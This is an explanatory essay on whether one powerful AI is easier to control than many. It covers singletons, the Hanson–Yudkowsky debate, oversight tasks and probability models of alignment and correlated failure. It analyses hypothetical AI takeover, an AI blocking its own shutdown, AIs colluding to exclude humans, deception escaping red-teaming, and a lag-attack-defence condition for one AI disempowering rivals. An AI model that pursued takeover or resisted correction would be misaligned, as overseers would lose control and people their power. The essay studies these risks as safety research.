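# Is one powerful AI easier to control than a market of many?

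## What is being compared

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether one powerful AI system would be easier to control than many systems with different owners. Much of the disagreement concerns AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Nobody knows whether the most capable agents will belong to one organisation or be spread across the economy, and people could still influence which happens.

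Those who favour a single system argue that if people control it, they have only one thing to inspect and correct, and no rival system can undermine that control. An economy of competing agents can go wrong in many more places, and nobody is responsible for the whole. Critics reply that a single controller is also a single point of failure.

A separate worry is that a market of AI agents could harm people as badly as any ruler could, even if no agent aimed to, because competition rewards whatever is profitable.

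### Singletons, markets and poles

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, presumably because they could challenge it.

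A singleton need not be an AI. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans. Some of his examples have no ruler in the ordinary sense. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values, and Bostrom counts those values and the people who hold them as the "agency". In another, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another, holdouts do better by joining, and the code could spread until it coordinates behaviour everywhere.

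A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. It could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life. The term means little more than that someone or something has the final say. A busy market could exist under a singleton, so the two options in the debate are not strict opposites. Bostrom thought that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and listed advantages and disadvantages of having one.

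A market of agents consists of many AI agents, with different owners or goals, that trade and compete while no one directs the whole. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar, a "sandbox economy" of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. In one of its examples, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, and their personal assistant agents bid for it through a third agent. One assistant gives way in exchange for a payment from the other, and can later spend that money on a request that matters more to its user.

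The agents in such markets answer to many different people and organisations, so there may be no single party that can see the whole system. They can also make thousands of decisions in an instant, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude that real-time human oversight will often be impossible and that guardrails have to be in place beforehand. The point about speed would apply equally to one very fast system. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds that a designer can never fully specify what an AI agent should aim for, just as a contract can never cover every circumstance. Even if an agent is good at optimising, its designer cannot be sure what it is optimising.

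Writers on AI also distinguish unipolar outcomes, in which one AI system holds decisive power, from multipolar outcomes, in which several systems hold comparable power. The usual test of "decisive" is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter version, in which the leader has an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make.

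A multipolar outcome requires more than having several AI systems. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) uses the word "competition" only for cases where the systems have different goals, each has only part of the power, and none can destroy or control the others. Ten systems that shared a goal and acted together would be more like a single power.

The vocabulary can also mislead because writers count different things. In *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, for instance, an outcome is unipolar when a single nation gains the decisive advantage, and a nation could presumably do that with one AI system or with a million. A world republic that licensed thousands of comparable AI systems would be a singleton, although the AI systems would be multipolar.

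None of these labels determines how people fare. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes this point about the worst outcomes. It describes the key risk as humans permanently and collectively losing power, whether to one AI system or to many.

### Models, instances and owners

Comparing one AI with many requires deciding whether to count models, instances, owners or something else. A model is a trained AI system, stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights. An instance is one running copy of a model. Weights are easy to copy, so thousands of instances can share the same ones. An owner is the person or organisation on whose behalf an instance runs.

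Suppose that 1,000 agents are at work in some industry. They could stand in at least three different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Models | Instances | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm runs 1,000 copies of one model | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 firms each run a copy of the same model | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 firms each run a model of their own | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When one firm runs all 1,000 copies, it has the authority to change or halt every one, but a fault in the weights is present in all of them. When each firm runs its own model, a fault in one need not appear in the others, but no firm can halt its competitors' agents. The middle arrangement is the easiest to misunderstand because it has many owners, like a market, but only one model, like a single system. Someone who argues that many agents are safer than one because their mistakes will differ must show that the firms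 run different models, as in the bottom row of the table, and not just that there are many firms.

Sharing a model also has attractions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agents in a group may be copies of a single base model, and counts this as an advantage for coordination because copies are less likely to have conflicting goals. Whether this helps an overseer depends on what the copies coordinate to do.

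Real cases may be harder to sort than the table suggests. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets a future version of Claude improve a slow home internet connection. It spawns seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on another company's model. A cluster of small open-source agents probes the router and nearby access points, and the household's Alexa coordinates with the rest. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the instance that approved one of the routings.

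This story might contain eighteen Claude agents or one, depending on whether identical copies with separate tasks and memories count separately. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties an action to the human responsible for it, so counting by it roughly means counting owners. "Thick" identity picks out the agent that acted, meaning a lasting unit with coherent goals. That unit might not match any model or instance, since a cluster of copies may share a goal, work against one another, or do some of both.

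*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) faces a similar problem in counting AI individuals, because people can clone a system, move it between machines or fork it into diverging versions. One alternative it considers is estimating the amount of computation. That avoids the question of identity, but it would be little help to an overseer who needs to know whom to hold responsible.

### What overseers have to do

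An overseer is a person or institution responsible for keeping AI systems' behavior within acceptable bounds. This job can be divided into four tasks: seeing what happens, judging whether it is acceptable, correcting it if not, and stopping the system when correction is not enough.

The division follows older ideas about control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and shows how each part can fail in its own way. It also draws on a scheme from management theory in which a detector measures what is happening, an assessor compares this with what should be happening, and an effector changes behaviour if the two differ. A communications network carries information between these three parts. Correcting and stopping are both forms of intervention, but they need different means. To correct a system, an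 overseer has to change what it does while it runs or reverse something it has done. To stop it, an overseer only has to halt it, preferably without causing further damage.

The European Union's AI Act contains much the same list for "high-risk" AI systems. *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to monitor a system and notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and an overseer who sees everything could still judge badly because of it.

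An arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another:

- The firm with 1,000 copies may keep complete logs of their actions and employ far too few people to read them. It has the means to see, but it cannot judge.
- A regulator may notice that agents from 1,000 firms are together causing harm, and may judge the matter correctly, yet have no legal power to halt them all.
- An off switch may work perfectly while nobody can tell when to use it.
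- Halting an agent that has already spent its owner's money does not bring the money back, so an overseer who can stop a system may still be unable to correct what it did.

Control also depends on strength and speed. Chin and colleagues use the example of a heating system, which needs enough power to warm a room in a blizzard and has to check the temperature often enough. A thermostat that took one accurate reading a year would be useless, and so would an overseer who reviewed an AI system's decisions correctly but only after their effects had spread.

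Control also does not require direct command. A delivery company, in another of Chin and colleagues' examples, does not steer its trucks. It sets routes and schedules and may offer a bonus for timely deliveries, so that drivers who pursue their own goals also serve the company's. Much of the oversight of a market of agents would probably have to work like this, through rules and incentives. *Distributional AGI Safety* makes a related observation: most existing safety methods assume a single powerful system, whereas keeping a network of agents safe resembles governing a system more than it resembles aligning one mind. (An AI system is aligned if its goals fit what the relevant humans want.)

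Alignment is more complicated with many agents. Chin and colleagues distinguish vertical alignment, between an agent and the larger body it serves, from horizontal alignment, between agents at the same level. Each of the 1,000 firms could have an agent that served it faithfully, and the agents could still work against each other. Agents that cooperated well, on the other hand, might collude against their customers.

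### Controlling an AI and using that control well

So far "control" has meant that some humans can get an AI system to do what they intend, whether or not they intend anything good. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people and institutions that AI makes powerful to use it for the common good.

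Solving one problem does not solve the other. A dictator might have an AI system that follows every instruction exactly, which would solve the control problem but leave the citizens no better off. A well-meaning international body might have a system it cannot steer. For this reason, Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to someone, since one group can be in control in the same situation where another has lost it. When we claim that humans control an AI, we therefore need to specify which humans.

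*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one and many superintelligent systems "a real dilemma". A single system would have absolute power over humanity, which would greatly tempt whoever could direct it. That temptation is mainly a political problem. Competition between several systems could go very badly for at least some people, even if every system served its owner as intended.

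In that second case there may be no villain and no AI system in charge. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so under their definition people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In one of their examples, people swamp a court with fake evidence they generated with AI, and the judges can no longer reliably do their job.

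## The 2008 dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might learn to improve its own design, quickly become far more capable than any human, and then be able to take over the world. Hanson expected progress to spread across an economy of AIs or "ems" (computer emulations of human brains). Their posts, with some of their comments, form the core of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.

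Yudkowsky and Hanson mostly debated speed, but they also disagreed about whether anyone should want a singleton. That second disagreement is relevant to whether one AI would be easier to control than many.

### An argument in four premises

Someone who thinks a single AI would be simpler to oversee could argue as follows:

1. A single AI has one set of goals to check.
2. It has no rivals, so nobody has to predict how competing agents will affect one another.
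3. The people who run it have no competitors, and so no pressure from competition to cut corners on safety.
4. If something goes wrong, there is one place to intervene.

It would follow that the overseers of one AI have fewer things to get right than the overseers of a market.

This version is reconstructed from points that several writers make separately. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay about futures with one dominant AI or many, probably comes closest to stating the conclusion. It argues that if only one AI will end up in charge, the problem becomes in some sense "very simple". People have to find out how to align that AI, and those who know how have to build it before anyone else builds one. The essay does not call this easy, because with only one AI there is only one attempt.

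*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research organisation Forethought, contains something like the second and third premises. It pictures several AI projects as blobs that merge into one. Merging changes how the projects interact, ends the race between them, and leaves less to protect from intruders. But the paper counts projects, and one project could run any number of agents.

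In 2008, Yudkowsky claimed that a world without a singleton, or something that served the same function, would go badly. It is easy to mistake this for the claim that a single AI would be easy to control, which he did not make. Bostrom also argues for a singleton mostly on the grounds that a world without one would go badly.

### Bostrom's advantages and disadvantages

Bostrom thought that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that might defeat a world of many independent powers. He listed four:

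- **Arms races.** These could end in enormous destruction or extinction, and they are costly even when no war follows.
- **A race to colonise space.** Hanson had built a model in which competing colonists burn up the resources of the cosmos in their hurry to get ahead.
- **Extreme inequality.** One state, group or person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to take most of the resources. That could itself produce a singleton, but one that people set up beforehand might share the benefits more fairly.
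- **Bad evolutionary paths.** Nothing guarantees that competition will favour beings or societies that we would think worthwhile. A singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed.

All four describe what a singleton could do for the world if it were good, but they give little reason to think people could inspect or correct it. The point about arms races does support the third premise, since a singleton would have no rivals to race against.

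Bostrom's main worry about a singleton was that it might be bad. States can go bad too, but when a singleton does, so does the whole civilisation: "All the eggs are in one basket." When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system today, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene, and some of its people may leave. It also gets technology from abroad, and the example of more successful neighbours can inspire reform or revolution. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbours. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside its borders as insurance.

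He added that some singletons would need expensive layers of bureaucracy. Trying to create one by force would be dangerous while other powers could still resist, though trying to prevent one could be dangerous too. If surveillance and mind control let a singleton put down every internal challenge, it might last forever, and a mistake in its design might never be corrected.

### "Total Tech Wars" and "Singletons Rule OK"

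Hanson's post "Total Tech Wars", published on 29 November 2008, described a total war as a conflict in which one side believes that the other is committed to total victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that neither can gain except at the other's expense. That side will then refuse to cooperate, tolerate little dissent at home, and put everything it has into growing and fighting. According to Hanson, a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. People can frame any new technology as the start of such a war, and the bigger the technology, the more it encourages those who are behind and frightens those who are ahead. Hanson pleaded with people not to frame technology this way. He noted that most conflicts in our society take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely do others much harm, and he wanted firms that made ems to seek profits and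 come to depend on one another.

Yudkowsky answered that some technologies are winner-take-all regardless of how people talk about them. He distinguished three cases. Progress may be smooth enough that nobody can dominate even if everyone keeps secrets. It may be somewhat steep, so that a leader will pull ahead only if it keeps its discoveries to itself. Or it may contain cliffs, where one more discovery gives somebody the option of taking over the world. Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy could occur only in the second case, and Yudkowsky believed that AI belonged to the third.

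Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that has a decisive lead and goals unlike ours. Sharing its technology and trading would be worth 10 units to it, and taking over the universe would be worth 1,000, so it would take over. The comparison leaves out the chance of failure. If a failed attempt were worth nothing, an AI that maximised expected value would attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success was above 1%, since 1% of 1,000 is 10. It could therefore start a ruinous conflict that it would almost certainly lose. Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that he would need a very good argument before believing that AI was so much more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

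The next day Yudkowsky published "Singletons Rule OK", in which he called the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He expected that many powerful agents, each able to physically attack any other, would spend huge amounts of energy on defence and deterrence. With no central system of property rights, they would also race to seize whatever parts of the cosmos nobody yet owned, and the agents that spread fastest would crowd out nearly everything else. A future that could have been full of happy, safe beings would mostly go to waste. He took the ideas of the race and the fast-spreading agents from Hanson's own papers.

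Yudkowsky also argued that any future in which nobody can practise slavery must have some way of preventing agents from doing certain things with their own computers. He imagined a serial killer's mind-descendant owning and defending a star-powered computer with a septillion captive minds inside. To rule out such cases everywhere, the future would need "certain stable global properties".

Yudkowsky said that a good outcome needed such properties "if not a singleton", which left room for something less than a single ruler. If no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over, his fallback was for uploaded humans to set up a kind of constitutional operating system, in which majority vote or something like it would control the most basic permissions. He also mentioned binding agreements between AIs, which the parties could enforce by examining one another's source code.

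A reader suggested in the comments that a hundred concerned neighbours could aim giant lasers at the torturer and threaten him into stopping. Another pointed out that a shared moral code with the means to enforce it was already one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. The first replied that in that case we live in a singleton now. Yudkowsky raised a more practical objection. He asked how the neighbours would know what was going on inside, since they could have enough force to stop the torturer without being able to see that they should.

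Hanson partly conceded the main point, agreeing that it was not obvious that people would reject a singleton if they could choose what kind they got. But he worried about the total war that creating one might require. He wrote that if a group announces that it is building an AI and plans for the AI to take over the world, that sounds like a declaration of war on everyone else. Yudkowsky protested that he was writing a computer program, had not stabbed anyone, and cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket.

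Hanson compared the situation to a human stepping on an ant. The human may not think of it as war, but he could be badly hurt if he revealed his intention and had greatly underestimated the ant's ability to fight back. So even if no AI can take over the world easily, projects that announce plans for a takeover could provoke serious conflict. This objection applies whether or not the finished singleton would be good. Yudkowsky's vision of waste among rival powers does not answer it, because people would have to get through the conflict first.

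### Acton's dictum

Another reader objected to singletons on political grounds. Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely, and the reader argued that whoever controls a singleton has absolute power. That power would corrupt a single ruler, while members of a ruling group would fight over control. Democratic control did not reassure him, because democracies can also be rushed into disaster, and whoever wrote the first constitution would have to turn down the chance to be king. He expected that a tyrant would eventually take over the system and that no one could remove the tyrant. The reader preferred a world of contending powers, even with a great many casualties, because power would at least be divided some of the time.

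Yudkowsky replied that "Acton is for humans." He argued that corruptibility is a specific human tendency, which an AI would not have unless something put it there, and he thought it would be easy to avoid. But he added that it was not simple to work out how to create a friendly AI at all, or to trust the humans who set it up.

Yudkowsky reasonably replies that power need not change an AI's character as it changes a dictator's, but an AI can be dangerous without being corruptible. The AI in his example takes over the universe because doing so serves the goals it already had.

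The reply also works much better for a singleton that acts on its own fixed values and that nobody can redirect, because once it is running there may be no human left for power to corrupt. If people keep control of the AI, as the four premises suppose, they have absolute power and Acton's dictum fully applies to them. They could use the AI to seize power for themselves. Taking away their control would remove that temptation, but also the chance to correct a badly built AI.

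### Testing, policing and the ring

In "Stuck In Throat", also from 30 November, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's position and explained where he disagreed. He took Yudkowsky to believe that an AI could go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, and that nobody could then contain it. Hanson agreed that if this were true, and if nobody could stop other people's attempts, the only reasonable strategy was to try to build a friendly AI first. But he found the speed very hard to believe. (Yudkowsky later wrote that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years.) Among other doubts, Hanson wondered whether the AI's creators could slow its growth as it neared human level and see what its goals were.

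Hanson returned to this on 5 December in "Friendly Projects vs. Products", where he separated two worries. The first, about projects, is whether the race will create winners and losers, and how the winners will treat the losers. Competitors can reduce this danger by joining forces, sharing information or buying shares in one another. The second, about products, is whether the AIs will cooperate with their creators or rebel. Yudkowsky answered at once that the second was his main concern.

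Hanson thought that developers who took the problem seriously would isolate their AIs, test their values, and slow down enough to keep track. Yudkowsky did not believe that would work. He argued that a friendly AI would have to modify itself a billion times in a row without changing its ultimate values. Those values would also have to be exactly right from the start, since one missing or distorted value could turn a utopia into a dystopia. Tests could not establish either, he thought, because the AI would later face different conditions from those in the tests. He admitted he did not know how to build such an AI. Hanson asked why watching an AI develop through near-human levels would reveal nothing useful about its later values. Six days later, Yudkowsky repeated only that testing was not sufficient, in a list of positions he deliberately did not justify.

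Later experience gives Hanson some support. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, without seeing it or its predecessors. After a few years of trial and error on earlier systems, developers had methods that worked reasonably well. The essay counts repeated attempts as an advantage of having many AIs. But those attempts were possible because the early systems were too weak for a mistake to be final, and a single careful project could also learn from weak systems. If a system able to take over went wrong, neither one project nor many could count on another attempt.

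On 9 December the two discussed how selfish agents would get along. Yudkowsky had written that if humans were truly selfish, the economy would fall apart or have to spend vastly more on policing itself. Hanson replied in "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?" that economists understand how selfish creatures cooperate, and that a global economy could survive, though policing might cost somewhat more. Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant selfish beings with limited human attention. He said AIs would do much better, because they could watch all their investments at once and read the source code of their advisers. He feared an economy of rapidly improving AIs because they would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal systems.

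In "Singletons Rule OK", the danger was that powerful agents could not stop fighting and grabbing resources, whereas here it is that they cooperate too well. Both dangers could be real in different circumstances, since AIs might settle their affairs peacefully on Earth and still race one another to distant stars. But the dangers need different remedies, because better agreements between AIs would reduce the waste from conflict and might also make it easier to exclude humans.

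Hanson was more hopeful. In "Two Visions Of Heritage", posted the same day, he suggested that future beings would probably enforce limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. He thought even a tiny fraction of their vast income would be plenty for humans who no longer produced anything. He portrayed Yudkowsky as wanting a small team of geniuses to build a god that would rule everyone according to the team's wishes.

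Yudkowsky rejected this description. On 11 December he wrote that the builders of a friendly AI should have it work out what the human species as a whole would want after full reflection, and act on the parts that fitted together, rather than give it their own political ideals or personal values. Hanson answered that this was still the builders' choice, and that many people would regard it as an act of war however fair the builders thought it. He added that if an AI's rise took two years and was visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was hardly unheard of. Such secrecy would make oversight harder, because it would hide the AI from outsiders who might notice a fault as well as from people who might attack it.

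In the last post of the series, on 15 December, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson imagined a dozen people standing around a ring of power on a pedestal. If no deal were possible and somebody was about to grab the ring, Hanson said, he would try to grab it first if he thought he would use it better. Others might kill him before he reached it, but if he got it, he would seek advice and make no sudden moves. He approved of Yudkowsky's working on such plans and objected only that people who overestimated the chance of this scenario would neglect more likely ones. By the end, the two disagreed much more about whether such power would be there to take than about whether a decent person might take it.

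### How well the premises hold up

A single powerful AI has only one set of goals to check, which is an advantage if somebody can check it. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that nobody could, and he expected a mistake to ruin everything. A market of many AIs has far more sets of goals to check, but if power is spread widely enough, some checks can fail without disaster.

A single set of goals may also be enormously complicated. Yudkowsky's proposal would require the AI to combine what billions of people would want after reflection. And the goals have to stay the same while the AI changes, because an overseer who approved the original AI would not have approved its successors. Suppose each of the billion self-modifications in his scenario carried an independent one-in-a-billion risk of altering the AI's values. The chance of at least one alteration would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000, or about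 63%.

A single mind can still be complex inside. In another post from early December, Yudkowsky compared a single human ability to the final product of an economy, in which specialised parts of the brain pass information along production lines. He was explaining why AIs with different designs would have trouble exchanging what they had learned. He argued that even two minds running identical code could form concepts that amounted to different languages. People trying to read an AI's thoughts would presumably face at least as much difficulty.

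With only one powerful AI, nobody has to predict how rival AIs will interact, though overseers may still have to deal with thousands of instances of the same model. They also lose whatever protection rivals would have provided. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, aligned AIs could contain a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals, as long as attacking is not much easier than defending. If it is much easier, a single rogue could do immense damage or take over, and every additional AI is another chance of producing one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single organisation typically spends less on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) than a whole field of competitors, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to go unnoticed. This seems plausible, but it depends on competitors being able to examine one another's systems.

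A singleton faces no competitive pressure once it exists, but its builders may have many competitors until then. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* notes that if the first project to succeed will control the future, the trade-off between safety and speed becomes extremely sharp. If no leader can lock in its advantage, a project that is a few months late loses only some market share. Developers who expect a singleton could therefore be most careless just before the one attempt that has to succeed. Merging projects would help, although Forethought is unsure how a single Western project would affect racing with China. In a market, competitive pressure may never be as intense, but it never ends, and over time it may reward AIs that care less about people.

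Finally, having one place to intervene is useful only if the AI allows the intervention. If the AI itself is the singleton, it can by definition prevent internal threats, including an overseer trying to switch it off. To remain in control, people would have to be part of the top-level agency, with the AI as their instrument. An AI that reliably let them play that role would already be aligned in the respect that matters most for oversight. The fourth premise therefore assumes much of what the overseers would need to achieve.

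## A model of the chances: one agent, or many that may fail together

If nobody can be sure of aligning a powerful AI, the choice between one AI and many depends partly on probabilities. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat it that way in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They assume that at least one AI plans strategically, seeks power and can improve itself, and they ask how likely a single AI is to end up in control. They first consider which outcome people should hope for.

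### The 10% thought experiment

Suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. In a unipolar outcome, one superintelligent AI defeats all the others, and there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. In a multipolar outcome, many superintelligent AIs compete and cooperate, and by the law of large numbers about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the multipolar outcome is probably better for humanity, because people would be nearly certain to have some powerful advocates.

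They add that humanity might survive even if most of the AIs were misaligned, as long as a "critical mass" were aligned. Humans might also keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international relations.

The main danger of having many AIs is war. If they fight one another for a long time without a winner, humans could die as bystanders, no matter how many of the AIs are on their side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if lasting conflict is likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI, but they still tentatively judge that many are safer than one.

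The thought experiment doesn't settle how much good an aligned tenth would do, because a tenth of the population need not hold a tenth of the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention elsewhere in the paper that aligned systems may face an "alignment tax", where the extra constraints make them slightly less capable. The aligned AIs would then hold less than a tenth of the power. The tax would also worsen the prospects for a single AI, by making an aligned one less likely to win a race to be the only one.

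### Four ways for failures to combine

Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on how many of them need to be good and whether they tend to fail together.

Suppose any one bad agent is fatal. If 100 agents each have an independent 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the hundred to be as safe as a single agent with a 99% chance, each would need a chance of about 99.99%. At the 10% rate in the thought experiment, two agents would both be aligned only 1% of the time.

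If one aligned agent is enough, having more agents improves the odds. With 20 agents that each have a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, compared with 10% for a single agent.

If each agent has a 10% chance of being aligned, a large population will almost never have the aligned majority people may need. With only 11 agents, the chance of a majority is already about 0.03%. Adding agents helps only when each one is more likely to be aligned than not. If each has a 60% chance, 101 agents would have an aligned majority about 98% of the time.

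Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's conclusion depends heavily on the size of the "critical mass" of aligned agents, which lies somewhere between one agent and a majority. Suppose 100 agents each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned. If protecting humanity takes at least 5 aligned agents, the chance of having enough is about 98%, but if it takes at least 20, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

All these figures assume that the agents' outcomes are independent. If every agent is a copy of one model, and the question is whether training gave that model the right goals, then either all of them are aligned or none are. Twenty agents at 10% each would then give people a 10% chance, the same as one agent would.

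Real groups probably fall between full independence and a fully shared fate. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes this with a single number, ρ, which is 0 when agents' errors are independent and close to 1 when there is "near-perfect groupthink". For a rough idea of what ρ does, imagine that with probability ρ all the agents share one fate, and that otherwise their fates are independent. The correlation between any two of them is then ρ, and the chances of a good outcome are as follows:

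| Case | Independent | ρ = 0.5 | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, each 99% likely to be safe, and all must be safe | 37% | 68% | 99% |
| 20 agents, each 10% likely to be aligned, and one is enough | 88% | 49% | 10% |
| 20 agents, each 10% likely to be aligned, and more than half must be | under 0.0001% | 5% | 10% |

Correlated failures remove most of the benefit of having many agents when people are counting on one agent to make up for another's failure. But correlation helps when a single failure would be fatal, because the agents' separate risks no longer add up. If any bad agent could cause a catastrophe, a thousand copies of one carefully checked model might be safer than a thousand different models. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that a more diverse population of AIs may be harder for any one of them to dominate, but that people may not be able to align them all with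 the same method.

### How often AI systems fail together

Several recent studies have measured how often language models (the kind of AI behind most current agents) make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models agreed substantially more often if they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, which suggests that models may make increasingly similar mistakes as they improve.

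Using models from different companies does not stop them from failing together. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models from different developers had to determine the outcomes of questions that people had bet on. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When one model failed, the others often failed on the same question, typically because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Training any one model better would not necessarily fix this, because the fault usually lay in the evidence.

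*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates these two sources of shared error. It tested language models as observers of a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Some teammates were harder to read than others, and this alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected from independent observers. Copies of the same model shared even more errors than this predicted. Mixing different models removed those extra shared errors, but not the ones that came from hard-to-read teammates.

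How agents communicate can also affect whether they fail together. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compared agents that worked separately with agents that passed answers down a chain or debated them. Chains and debates often made the agents more likely to be right or wrong together. The correlations were much stronger on two tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness than on tests of mathematics and other reasoning. Discussion can spread a correct answer, but when five agents agree after a debate, an overseer has fewer than five independent opinions.

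Agreement is therefore a weak sign that agents are right. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites an experiment in which three agents sorted cases by urgency. They made joint errors 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and 57.2% of errors occurred while the agents agreed. An overseer who stepped in only when they disagreed would have missed more than half of the errors.

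The effect on safety checks could be large. Suppose three AI checkers each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same fault 0.1% of the time. If ρ is 0.6, which is within the range for the three models in the betting study, the simple model above gives a rate of about 6%, sixty times as high.

These experiments measured wrong answers, though, while the thought experiment is about wrong goals. Two models might misread the same ambiguous document without sharing a desire for power, or have similarly bad goals but make different factual errors. Copies of one model are the most likely to share both kinds of fault, and the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 may be an example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists correlated failures among the risks of systems with several agents, but adds that evidence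 from systems in use is still limited.

### Attack, defence and repeated attempts

Whether one bad agent is fatal depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending. If defence is easy enough for aligned AIs to contain a bad one, people need only enough aligned AIs to contain it. A single aligned AI would be enough only if it could protect people from all the others by itself.

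The balance can change with how much each side spends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on research in cybersecurity, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a computer system has 100 unknown flaws, and the attacker finds one at random while the defender finds and repairs one at random, the attacker's flaw will still be open 99% of the time. If the defender repairs 90 flaws, an attacker who knows only one will usually fail, but an attacker who has found ten will still have at least one that works about 67% of the time, so the defender must repair nearly all the flaws to be safe.

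This suggests that AI tools that find and repair flaws could favour defence if people used them thoroughly enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend such tools partly because they would make it harder for a misaligned AI to disempower humans.

The balance also determines how much people gain from the repeated attempts that a world of many AIs allows. Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the chance rises by ten percentage points with each further attempt as developers learn from their failures. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then about 85%, compared with 41% if they learn nothing.

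But that calculation ignores the harm failed attempts can do. If each failure had a 20% chance of causing irreversible disaster, people would survive five failures only about a third of the time. Repeated attempts are valuable only when defence is strong enough for people to survive a bad AI and shut it down.

### When one AI defeats the rest

The comparison between one AI and many also assumes that many will remain. A powerful AI might attack its rivals because they could interfere with its plans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose the lag-attack-defence model to work out when such an attack would succeed.

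In the simplest version there are two AIs. Each goes through a "takeoff", which begins when it comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence. The model uses three other lengths of time:

- **Lag time** is how long after the first AI the second begins its takeoff.
- **Attack time** is how long the first AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers an undefended rival.
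- **Defence time** is how long the second AI needs, after takeoff, to prepare a defence.

The first AI can attack once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second has a defence ready once the lag time, its own takeoff time and the defence time have passed. Takeoff takes equally long for both, so it cancels out. The first AI therefore prevails when

attack time < lag time + defence time.

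The lag gives the first AI an advantage even if attacking and defending take the same amount of time. To survive, the second must defend quickly enough to make up for its late start.

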